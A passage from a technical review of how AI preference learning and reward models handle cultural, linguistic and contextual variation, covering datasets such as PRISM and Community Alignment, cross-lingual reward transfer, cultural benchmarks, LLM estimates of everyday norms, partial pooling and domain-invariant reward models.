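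Most preference datasets rarely include such comparisons, because the candidate responses are sampled independently. On average across the 21 models, only 15 per cent of sets of four responses included a traditional one, and 30 per cent included a survival one. If every response had the same independent chance of being traditional, about 4 per cent of responses would be traditional, since 1 − 0.96⁴ is roughly 0.15. Making the models choose words more randomly didn't reliably increase the variety of values.

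Zhang, Milli and colleagues propose a remedy called negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by asking a single model for all four responses at once, with the instruction that the responses should "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival response to 53 per cent, although the instruction named neither value.

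They then tested whether this helps a model learn. Using PRISM's prompts, they compared candidate responses drawn independently from one model, PRISM's original candidates from 21 models, and negatively correlated candidates from one model. GPT-4o simulated a person with a single strong value, such as tradition, and chose between the responses. They trained models on these choices and checked how often the new answers expressed that value better than the old ones. The three fine-tuning methods did little better than chance with independently drawn candidates, even when 21 models supplied them. The methods succeeded about 70 to 90 per cent of the time with negatively correlated candidates from a single model.

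This is convincing evidence that similar candidates were blocking learning. It is weaker evidence that real users would be happier, because the same AI judge labelled the training data and scored the results, and few people care about only one value. The method can also expose only the differences that the model includes when it writes the candidates. The model might write a religious and a secular reply to a grieving user but leave out a local custom about when to visit the family.

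Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same question. The median annotator held 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which makes it easier to tell a lasting preference from a careless click.

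### Moving a reward model to another country

PRISM's records can be used to check how well a general reward model predicts choices in particular countries. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) did this for seven countries in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*. They tested a general reward model from the OpenAssistant project, then trained a separate copy on each country's data and tested each copy on participants whose ratings were not in its training data.

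| Country | General model | After training on the country's data |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% |
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% |

The general model was little better than guessing, which would be right half the time, at predicting which responses Mexicans would prefer. Training on local data improved predictions in Mexico but worsened them in South Africa. Some of the gains may be unrelated to nationality, since training on PRISM also adapts a model to short answers to questions about values and controversies.

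Oh and colleagues also tried to focus on what is distinctive about each country by training only on the choices that the general model got wrong, roughly a third to a half of the data. Average accuracy fell to 46.9 per cent, worse than guessing. One reason is probably that the model unlearned preferences the country shares with others. Another is that the discarded and retained choices don't divide neatly into shared and cultural ones, because a general model that is right less than 60 per cent of the time makes many ordinary mistakes and some participants rate carelessly.

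### Moving a reward model to another language

Collecting human choices in every language is expensive, so researchers have tested whether a reward model trained in one language works in others. In 2024, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues tried this for summarising in six languages and for open-ended dialogue in three. Reward models usually improved responses in languages they had not been trained on. In the best cases, people preferred the improved responses more than 70 per cent of the time. A reward model from another language sometimes worked better than one from the same language, perhaps because quirks that a reward model learned from the words of one language are harder for a language model to exploit in another.

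Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, went further and called English a common language for reward models. They trained one reward model on 86,000 English comparisons and others on machine translations of the same comparisons. They tested the models on translated versions of RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model picks the better of two responses. The table shows how many percentage points the English-trained model scored above or below the one trained in the test's language, for reward models built on Llama 3.2.

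| Test language | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +7.2 | +2.0 | +1.3 | +6.9 | +4.3 |
| Italian | +7.6 | +6.8 | +0.2 | +9.4 | +6.0 |
| Korean | +0.2 | +0.6 | +3.4 | +12.9 | +4.3 |
| Chinese | −14.0 | +4.1 | +1.4 | +26.7 | +4.6 |

The averages favour English everywhere, but the Chinese average combines a large loss in ordinary chat with a larger gain in reasoning, which includes mathematics and programming. It would have misled a developer who wanted a model for conversation in Chinese.

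More importantly, the Chinese-trained model was trained on translations of English data, not on the choices of Chinese people, so the experiment compared the same preferences expressed in two languages. It shows that a reward model's ability to recognise those preferences carries over between languages, but it did not test whether people in China and the United States want the same response.

Later tests have mostly kept this design. *M-REWARDBENCH*, by Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), covers 23 languages, but most of it is a translation of RewardBench, and the researchers removed prompts with English-specific concepts that were hard to translate. The correct response is also the same in every language, so if Turkish speakers preferred the other response to a question, a reward model that predicted this would be marked wrong.

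In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used preferences learned in English to judge responses in four other European languages. The judgments agreed with GPT-4o's 61 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent in English. Agreement was highest when the method paired each non-English response with the English version of the prompt, and fell close to chance when it translated the response into English first. As before, the prompts were translations and an AI model decided which response was better.

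Summarising has a similar limitation, because success depends on a standard that varies little between cultures. A summary that leaves out the main point is bad in both Turkish and Spanish. But when someone asks whether to move in with an ageing parent, an answer that is fluent and helpful in one country may seem cold in another. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues expected less transfer on culture-specific tasks.

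### Tests of cultural judgment

Newer benchmarks test cultural awareness directly. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 questions in ten languages. For each question, a reward model must pick the one suitable response out of four. The best model was right 76.5 per cent of the time. Reward models did consistently well on safety and worst on values, where their accuracy also varied most between cultures.

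CARB also provides evidence that translated tests miss some of what matters on cultural tasks. The researchers used 17 reward models to train a language model, then measured the results on three tests of cultural knowledge and responses. The reward models' scores on M-RewardBench, a translated test, explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in these results, while their scores on CARB explained more than 60 per cent.

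Some reward models seemed to respond to the wrong things. When the researchers changed the central cultural fact in a response, the best reward models changed their scores a lot, as they should. Weaker ones reacted more to rewording, a change of language or the removal of an explicit cultural label. Such a model might reward an answer for mentioning Chinese culture even if the custom it describes is wrong.

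In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by leaving the relevant norm unstated. A scenario might describe a dinner but not what the hosts would think of a guest who leaves food on the plate. They had reward models choose the best of 16 responses to each scenario on two tests, CultureForest and their own NormCompass. The table compares seven general reward models with a small one they trained on cultural scenarios.

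| How the response was chosen | NormCompass (1 to 5) | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| By the general reward models | 3.60 to 3.83 | 54.5 to 56.2 |
| By the culturally trained reward model | 3.92 | 60.2 |

On CultureForest, all seven general models did worse than random choice, and worse with 16 responses to choose from than with eight. Having more responses seems to have given them more chances to pick something polished but culturally wrong. Most of them beat random choice on NormCompass, however, so general reward models have some use for cultural questions. The culturally trained model had an advantage on NormCompass because the AI grader used there had also labelled its training data, so its lead on CultureForest is better evidence.

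Training with a general reward model had a much larger effect. When Yuan and colleagues trained a small language model to get high ratings from one, its NormCompass score rose from 3.27 to 3.52, but its CultureForest score fell from 56.2 to 24.0. A fall this large may reflect worse answers in general as well as cultural mistakes.

CARB and NormCompass record what people in each culture prefer only indirectly. CARB's questions about values come from an international survey, but GPT-4o translated them and language models wrote the responses. The models received a matching cultural description to write the right answer and a mismatched one to write the wrong answers. Human annotators then checked a sample. NormCompass takes its norms from existing collections, and its grader is given the norm before scoring. The grader agreed with human graders about as well as they agreed with each other, which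 shows only that it applies the stated norm as people would.

Both tests also tend to assume one right answer per culture, although most variation in values is within countries. A reward model could therefore score perfectly and still serve half of a country badly. Benchmarks in which people from a culture choose between responses in their own language are hard to find. Community Alignment could supply the data for such a benchmark in each of its five countries. It would measure which responses a reward model favours, not whether a language model can correctly estimate a country's norms.

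### From one task to another

Preferences learned from one kind of conversation may not fit another. People ask for help with tasks such as coding more often in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models, than in the PRISM dataset. OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, while some open models ranked higher. The difference in topics is only one possible cause, because PRISM's participants also differed from Chatbot Arena's visitors.

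Changing the language also affects some tasks more than others. For the ten best reward models on M-RewardBench, accuracy was lower in other languages than in English by an average of 6.2 points in chat and 6.0 in safety, but only 2.3 in reasoning. Gureja and colleagues also found that reward models switched their preferred answer between languages most often on chat questions. This would be expected if preferences carry over better where answers can be checked, since whether a sum is correct doesn't depend on who judges it.

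There is little direct evidence on whether a preference for helpfulness carries over to safety. In PRISM, participants gave lower ratings to responses that refused a request, and a reward model that learned this from everyday questions might also penalise refusing to help someone make a poison. Participants' ratings of a response on a given quality generally matched how much that quality had mattered to their choice, except for safety. Perhaps most of the responses they saw were safe enough that their choices reveal little about how much they care about safety.

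The same gap exists for expertise. Gârbacea argues that an engineer fixing a live system and a student learning to program need different explanations, and that averaging their choices loses this difference. The argument is plausible, but Gârbacea does not test it by training a reward model on beginners' choices and evaluating it on experts'. Domain-invariant reward models, which learn to ignore differences between kinds of data, might help when the subject changes, but they would not help when an engineer and a student type the same question, unless the model's input also identified who was asking.

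## Whether language models know which norms are local

A system could mark a norm as local without new data if it already knew how norms vary. For example, a household robot could ask its language model whether people in Lisbon mind shoes in the hallway, and compare the answer with the one for its last home. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tests this kind of knowledge against the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which people from 90 societies rated 150 combinations of behaviour and situation.

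The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating that people in a named society would give each combination, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). They averaged each model's five estimates for each society and combination.

### The size and the pattern of variation

A model can be wrong about how much societies differ, or about which societies are stricter. To measure the size of the variation, the researchers took each combination in turn and divided the spread (standard deviation) of the model's estimates across societies by the spread of the survey averages. To measure the pattern, they correlated the estimates with the survey averages across societies. Here is an invented example for singing on a bus:

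| | Survey | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First society | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Second society | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Third society | 1.0 | 0.4 | −1.0 |
| Spread, as a share of the survey's | | 40% | 100% |
| Correlation with the survey | | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Model A ranks the societies correctly but underestimates how much they differ. Model B predicts the right amount of variation but ranks the societies incorrectly, so a robot that relied on it would avoid singing in the society that minds singing least.

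The real models had both problems. The last column of the next table shows how well each model ranked the 150 combinations within each society, averaged over societies.

| Model | Spread between societies, as a share of the survey's | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.83 |
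| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The models are good at judging that laughing suits a party better than a funeral, but poor at judging which societies disapprove of it more. If ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.23 to 0.33 means that a model would correctly pick the stricter of two random societies 57 to 61 per cent of the time. Correcting for sampling error in the survey and inconsistency in the models' answers raises the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

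It is tempting to fix the first problem by doubling the gaps between a model's estimates, but this would make matters worse. Let $k$ be the model's share of the real spread and $r$ its correlation with the survey. If the model's estimates are right on average, their squared error, relative to the error from assuming that every society sits at the world average, is:

$$E = 1 + k^2 - 2rk$$

$E$ is 0.98 for a combination with GPT-5's average figures, $k=0.49$ and $r=0.27$, so the estimates are barely better than assuming that all societies are the same. Scaling them up to match the actual spread ($k=1$) raises $E$ to 1.46. The best correction shrinks each estimated gap from the average, multiplying it by $r/k$, or 0.55. GPT-5 therefore underestimates how much societies differ overall, but when it estimates that a society is 0.4 points above average, the best guess is about 0.2 points above.

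Most of the people surveyed were students, but even when Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 to estimate students' ratings specifically, its estimates had an average correlation of only 0.30 with the students' answers.

### Kissing, flirting and ordinary conduct

The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.12 for using a mobile phone and 0.07 for talking. In general, the more often people called a behaviour vulgar, the better the models estimated where people accept it. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences in vulgarity, so the training data contains more about them. This is plausible, but 15 behaviours are too few to easily rule out other explanations. The pattern is unfortunate for household robots, which have more to do with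 phone use and conversation than with vulgar behaviour.

In a test with 16 societies and 30 combinations, asking in the local language raised the correlations slightly, by 0.04 to 0.12. It also increased the spread, though not always in the right places. Claude Opus 4.6's spread doubled from 41 to 82 per cent of the survey's, while its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful comparison because people there answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the differences between the two countries, in English or in Arabic.

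When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. The fourth model's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. A robot that prompts a model without specifying its location may therefore get the model's estimate of American norms, though these default ratings were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey.

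The models were no better at identifying which behaviours had become more acceptable over time. The researchers also asked them to estimate ratings from twenty years earlier. Excluding headphones, whose rise is well known, three models got the direction of change right 45 to 50 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 62 per cent of the time.

### Missing knowledge or the wrong question

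These failures could mean that the models have little information about particular societies, or that the prompts didn't bring it out. Eriksson and colleagues caution that their results can't distinguish between these explanations, and that the models may also be bad at turning what they know into numbers. Within each society, the models spread their ratings more widely than people did, so a general tendency to avoid extreme ratings doesn't explain the failures.

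Models sometimes fail to use what they know. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın et al., 2025) gives the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o said orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. Several older models usually gave the local answer at least ten percentage points more often when the question was in English and began with "I live in" and the country's name than when it was in the local language and named no country. However, naming the country can't close the remaining gap on everyday norms, because those prompts already named the society.

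How the prompt describes the answer scale also matters. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) had two small open models answer 42 questions as respondents from the 30 countries in the European Social Survey. When the prompt gave the scale only as numbers, one model ranked the countries backwards on 11 questions, apparently because it misread which end of the scale was which. Labeling the ends in words largely fixed this. Again, the prompts about everyday norms already had such labels.

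There is some evidence that language models contain cultural knowledge that their answers don't reveal. *The Culture Within* (2026) found that three open models had similar internal representations of countries whose people gave similar answers to the World Values Survey. This held across 43 countries even after allowing for geography, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.44. But people discuss broad values much more than everyday norms, such as whether one may read a newspaper in a restaurant, so the finding may not extend to those norms. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) tests whether strengthening such internal signals draws out rarer cultural knowledge. If strengthening them also improved estimates of everyday norms, that would be good evidence that the prompts were at fault.

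### Unstable answers

The main objection to such research is that a model's answers may depend more on the questionnaire than on the model. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 opinion questions and changed only the order of the options or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between 15 countries' human answers.

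In another test, GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries more than in others when it had to favour one side. When it could also answer "no preference", it always chose that. Models told to answer as people from a given country still answered differently from people. Even with optimised prompts, their answers were on average almost twice as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from one another.

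This is a serious problem for anyone who asks a model one question about one country, but it is less damaging to the finding that models make societies look alike. For 30 of the combinations, Eriksson and colleagues asked directly how appropriate the behaviour was, and separately replaced the scale with one from 0 to 100. The spread stayed between 39 and 55 per cent of the survey's for every model and every version of the question. Before testing the last three models, they had also registered the prediction that models would make societies look alike, a safeguard that Khan and colleagues recommend.

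A follow-up with 12 models, Nguyen and Ahmad's *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), supports a similar distinction between general tendencies and exact positions. It confirmed that models lean towards Western self-expression values, but changing the tone of the prompt moved one model as far on a map of world values as some countries are from each other. In 42 per cent of measurable cases, noise from rewording and random sampling was larger than the differences between models. That figure is partly a product of the method, because noise will look large by comparison whenever the models agree. Repeated sampling is another partial remedy, because *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) finds that relying on a model's single most likely answer misestimates how well it matches people.

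### What a place expects and what a person wants

A model that knew every local norm could still misjudge an individual. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) wrote scenarios in which a norm conflicts with someone's preference. In one, a guest in India wants to start eating while the food is hot, but guests are expected to wait for the host. They asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate.

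The gap between the two answers was modest, and its direction varied by country. Brazilians and Indians were more willing to follow the preference themselves than to call it appropriate, while the reverse was true of Americans and South Africans. People agreed with each other least about scenarios set in their own country, perhaps because those who know a norm well also know when they can ignore it, while outsiders have a simpler understanding of it.

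The researchers then gave similar choices to six models, most of them small. Mistral's model almost always followed the norm, even when both people in the scenario preferred to ignore it, while Meta's Llama often followed the preference instead. The models predicted what people considered appropriate better than what people would do. They were worst at recognising which scenarios divide people. The highest correlation between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.24. GPT-4o wrote the preferences used in the study, so real guests may not share them.

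Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, studied disagreement using cultural consensus theory. This method from anthropology treats a group's answers as evidence of a shared answer key and measures how strongly the group agrees on it. They compared World Values Survey answers from people in ten countries with answers from ten models, each given six prompts per country.

On religion and corruption, the models' shared answers matched people's on at least 80 per cent of questions, but the models agreed with each other more than people do. They also agreed more than people do on science and technology, where their shared answers matched people's less than half the time. On happiness, in countries with little ethnic diversity, they agreed much less than people do. A system that treated agreement among models as a sign of a settled local norm would often be wrong. The comparison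 is somewhat unfair, however, because five of the ten models come from the Qwen family and may agree for that reason, and nobody had asked any model to imitate a varied population.

### The same model in a different task

A model's own values also change with the task it is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Some choices were about countries, such as which has the more interesting culture. Changing the task significantly changed the choices in 37 per cent of comparisons between tasks. Rewording the prompt, which they tested on one model, had a significant effect in only 10 per cent of cases.

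The models also ranked 50 outcomes, from receiving a dollar to nuclear war. The overall order hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. The rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another were much less stable, differing by a factor of 2.5 between tasks for the typical pair.

This study measured models' own preferences, not their estimates of local norms, so it doesn't show that those estimates change with the task. But a robot's planner needs both priorities and estimates of local norms, and the models tested on household scenes often kept their default priorities even when told to put another value first. A developer who has checked a model's priorities in a chat window should therefore check them again in the robot.

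### Using a model's guess

A model's guess is most useful as a starting point for what people in a society generally accept. On average, the four models' estimates were closer to a society's average ratings than the personal opinions of 46 to 82 per cent of its respondents, depending on the model. In some societies, though, a model did better than 5 per cent of respondents or fewer.

Models' guesses about which norms are local deserve less trust, particularly a guess that a norm is the same everywhere. Such a guess is weak evidence because models understate the differences between societies. A guess that a norm differs between two countries is a reason to check, especially if the norm concerns vulgarity. Eriksson and colleagues don't report whether the combinations on which a model predicts the most variation are the ones that vary most. A robot would need that information to choose which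 of its old habits to recheck.

Where survey data exist, they are probably a better guide than the model. In the European comparison, Wang found that the average answer of a country's regional neighbours was closer to its real average than the model's answer was on 41 of 42 questions. This may not hold for larger models or outside Europe, and neighbours' averages can't help with a rule that surveys haven't covered, like the one about shoes in the hallway.

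Newer models may also do better than the four tested on everyday norms, but GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5. That comparison is not quite fair, because only GPT-5 reasoned before answering. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests more directly whether models know how far a cultural norm applies.

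## Learning methods that separate stable preferences from the effects of context

A system that has already worked in several homes can compare them to judge which preferences are local, instead of relying on a language model's guess. A preference that had nearly the same weight in every home will probably have a similar weight in the next one, but the system will have to relearn any preference whose weight varied widely.

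### Partial pooling

Suppose a robot has worked in four homes and, in each, estimated one weight for putting knives away and another for clearing shoes out of the hallway. It could assume that a fifth home will match the average of the four, or it could ignore them and start from nothing. Partial pooling is a compromise between these extremes, as Gelman and Hill explain in the textbook chapter *Multilevel Linear Models*. It assumes that each home $j$ has its own weight, drawn from a bell curve that all homes share:

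$$w_j \sim N(\mu,\tau^2)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average weight across homes and $\tau$ is the spread of the homes' true weights. This spread is small for a portable preference and large for a local one.

| Preference | Home 1 | Home 2 | Home 3 | Home 4 | Average ($\mu$) | Spread ($\tau$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knives put away | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| Shoes out of the hallway | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.44 |

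The robot's estimates contain errors, so they vary more than the true weights do. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.3, error alone adds a variance of 0.3², or 0.09. The four knife estimates have a variance of 0.107, which leaves only 0.017 for real differences between homes, and $\tau$ is the square root of that. The shoe estimates have a variance of 2.167, nearly all of which comes from real differences between homes.

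Error can account for much of the variation in real data too. Meager (2019), in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, used this kind of model to combine seven randomised trials of small loans to poor households. About 60 per cent of the observed differences between the trials were sampling variation.

The best first guess for the fifth home is $\mu$, and the true weight should lie within two spreads of it about 95 per cent of the time. With $\beta=1$ in the Bradley-Terry model, the new family should accept between 85 and 91 per cent of the robot's offers to put knives away. For shoes the range is 8 to 97 per cent, so the four earlier homes are almost no help. Both ranges should be wider, because four homes are too few to estimate $\mu$ and $\tau$ precisely.

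Once the robot has some data from the fifth home, it combines them with the average:

$$\hat w_5=\lambda\mu+(1-\lambda)\,\bar w_5,\qquad \lambda=\frac{1/\tau^2}{1/\tau^2+1/s^2}$$

$\bar w_5$ is the estimate from the fifth home alone and $s$ is its standard error. Breheny, in lecture notes on Bayesian modelling, calls $\lambda$ the shrinkage factor because it sets how far the home's own estimate shrinks towards the average. Suppose the first week's data give an estimate of −1 for both preferences, with a standard error of 1. For knives, $\lambda$ is 0.98 and the combined estimate is 1.95, barely below the average, so the robot keeps putting them away. For shoes, $\lambda$ is 0.33 and the combined estimate is −0.51, compared with an average of 0.5, so the robot stops moving them.

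That is sensible if the result for knives was a fluke. But the family may really want the knives left out, perhaps because their fifteen-year-old cooks dinner. If every week is as informative as the first, their behaviour with knives will take 60 weeks to count as much as the average of the earlier homes, compared with half a week for shoes.

Researchers have applied the same idea to reward functions. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) uses it for several teachers who attempt the same task but have different preferences about how to do it. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each type of person separate weights on a shared list of features, and tries to infer a new person's weights from a few choices. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) learns one shared representation from all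 users and a separate reward function for each cluster of similar users. Each reward function also draws a little on the other clusters' data, which makes the estimates for small clusters more stable.

Partial pooling estimates how much homes differ but doesn't explain why they differ. The family with the teenager may care about safety as much as other families do. If so, the robot needs a better description of the danger rather than a new weight on safety.

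### Calibrated features

Calibrated features, which rescale each feature to suit the context, are meant for such cases. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues teach them to a robot arm in four steps:

1. The robot starts with a base feature, such as its hand's distance from the stove, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. It asks contextual queries. Each one shows the owner two scenes and asks in which the robot better respects that single feature. If the stove is off in both, the owner can answer that they are equal, however close the hand is.
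3. A small neural network learns the calibrated feature from the answers. It receives the base feature and a description of the whole scene, so it has to work out that the stove's heat matters and the laptop's position doesn't.
4. The robot then asks which of two scenes the owner prefers overall, and learns one weight for each calibrated feature.

The stove function from the researchers' simulations shows how behaviour can change while the weights stay the same. For a hand at 80 per cent of the maximum distance, the calibrated feature is 1 when the stove is off, 0.74 at half heat and 0.24 at full heat. At the maximum distance it is always 1. Suppose the owner gives this feature a weight of 1, and a detour at the maximum distance reduces convenience by half a point. The detour gains nothing when the stove is off, 0.26 points at half heat and 0.76 at full heat, so the robot should take it only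 at full heat.

In the simulations, the arm carried a block of varying weight, a cup of varying fullness or a utensil of varying sharpness. The main alternative methods learned a shared representation from up to 50 training tasks, without separating saliency from preference. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted which of two scenes a simulated user would prefer when context affected all three features.

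| Object carried | Calibrated features, 5 preference queries | Best alternative, 5 | Calibrated features, 10 | Best alternative, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| Cup | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Utensil | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

The lead was as large as 15 points when context affected only one feature. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that their method matched the alternatives' accuracy with a tenth of the preference queries.

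This saving doesn't include the 100 contextual queries needed for each feature. The comparison is fair, because the alternatives also got 100 or 300 queries in advance. But an owner with three features to teach would first have to answer 300 questions, so the method reduces the total number of questions only if the robot reuses the features in many tasks.

The researchers also ran a study with 12 people. Each answered 100 contextual queries about how a utensil's sharpness should affect the robot's distance from a person, and 100 about how the stove's heat should affect its distance from the stove. They then inspected the learned features on a screen and rated how well each matched what they wanted, on a scale from 4 to 28. The uncalibrated features averaged 12.3. Versions trained on 25, 50 and 100 queries averaged 19.4, 22.3 and 22.7, so 50 queries, which took about five minutes, were nearly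 as good as 100. This is encouraging evidence that people can teach calibrated features. The study didn't use these features to learn overall preferences or test them in a different home.

### Whether context changes saliency or the preference itself

The method assumes that context changes how much a feature matters but not what the person prefers. The simulations can't test this assumption because the researchers built it in when they generated the simulated users' choices from calibrated features with fixed weights.

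A good fit to real people's choices wouldn't settle the matter either, because choices reveal only the product of a weight and its feature.

A better test would compare answers to contextual queries with answers about overall preference. For example, an owner rushing a child to hospital might want the robot to take the shortest path, even past a hot stove. The owner would answer contextual queries about the stove as usual, because the stove is just as hot. Only the answers about overall preference would change, which would show that the weights had changed. Researchers could therefore learn the calibrated features once, estimate the weights separately in several contexts, and check whether the weights match.

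The same test might show why Chinese respondents wanted a robot to be tactful about a friend's outfit but honest about a stranger's. If they think a blunt remark hurts a friend more, the difference is in saliency. If they think it hurts both equally but still want tact for the friend, they give friends' feelings more weight.

Calibrated features may also be local. Before answering any queries, the 12 participants described what they wanted. Seven roughly agreed that the robot should keep further from the stove as the heat rises, but the other five each wanted something different. One wanted the robot to stay outside a fixed circle around the stove, and another made an exception when it was holding a spatula. A robot that brought one owner's calibrated features to the next home would therefore often be slightly wrong. It could instead start from the most common version and adjust it, which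 would amount to partial pooling of calibrated features.

### Reward models that ignore the domain

Developers of language models often have human choices from one kind of data, such as English conversations, but none from the kind they care about. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, call these the source and target domains. Their method, DIAL, needs human choices from the source but only unlabelled prompts and responses from the target.

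A language model first turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, known as an embedding. One added component, the reward head, turns the embedding into a score and learns from the human choices as an ordinary reward model would. Another, the critic, learns to score source embeddings higher than target embeddings. Training then adjusts the language model until the critic can no longer tell the two apart. Leaving out a technical penalty, the objective is:

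$$\min_{\theta,\,h}\Big[L_{\text{source}}(\theta,h)+\max_{d}\big(\bar d_{\text{source}}-\bar d_{\text{target}}\big)\Big]$$

$L_{\text{source}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the human choices, $\theta$ is the language model, and $h$ is the reward head. $d$ is the critic, and the bars mark its average score in each domain. The penalty keeps the critic's scores from changing too steeply, so the gap between the averages measures how far apart the two sets of embeddings are.

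Wu and Choudhury tested four kinds of transfer. The figures are accuracies except in the last row, which gives the rank correlation with human scores.

| Transfer | Ordinary reward model, source choices only | DIAL | Reward model trained on target choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal text to messy internet posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
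| Ten labelled safety examples to the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Fragments of student arguments to whole essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL improved on the ordinary reward model in every comparison. Across languages, it did as well as a model trained on choices in the target language. The gain for essays was small compared with the gap that remained, and a simpler method had a slightly higher rank correlation.

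These transfers changed the form of the text much more than the preference. As in the earlier tests across languages, the Korean, Thai and Chinese data were machine translated, this time from Reddit questions and answers. A language model rewrote the messy posts to produce the formal text. The results are therefore good evidence only that DIAL can recognise a shared preference in an unfamiliar form.

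The theory has the same restriction. Wu and Choudhury prove that the error in the target domain is no larger than the error in the source domain plus a term that grows with the distance between the domains. The proof assumes that one true reward function applies to both. If Korean users wanted different answers from American ones, the guarantee would not apply, and the method could hide the difference, because when the embeddings contain no information about the domain, the reward head has to give equivalent answers the same score in both. A developer should therefore use the method only for preferences that other evidence suggests hold across domains.

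DIAL can also match the wrong things with each other. Wu and Choudhury describe a task in which a model must pick the odd item out of a group of foods. Suppose each source group has one vegetable among fruits, and each target group has one fruit among vegetables. The model could satisfy both parts of its objective by treating the target's vegetables like the source's fruits. But it could also satisfy them by matching fruit with fruit and learning to pick whatever isn't fruit, which is always wrong in the target groups. In their experiments with five kinds of food, DIAL learned to find the odd item, while the ordinary reward model often did no better than chance. They recommend more varied target data to make such shortcuts less likely.

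### Learning generosity from a cooking game

DIAL starts from choices between texts. Another approach infers a group's preferences from what its members do, then applies them to a new task. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports one such study, an early version of which appeared as the preprint *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023).

Three hundred Americans, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, played a simple version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen, and each scores points by making onion soup. The participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other chef had to walk much further to fetch onions. Participants could put an onion on a counter between the two halves for the other chef to take, but this left them less time to make their own soup. The other chef was a computer program, though participants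 weren't told this, and it asked for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed.

In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup on average and White participants 0.14. The difference was statistically significant but explained only about 4 per cent of the variation between individuals. In the second round, participants took the harder side of the kitchen, and the program helped a random half of them. Those who got help roughly doubled their own sharing in the third round, and by then the difference between Latino and White participants was no longer significant.

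Oliveira and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a reward function for each group from its members' play. Both functions assigned a high value to having onions in one's own pot. The function learned from Latino participants assigned more value to an onion on the shared counter and to the other chef holding one.

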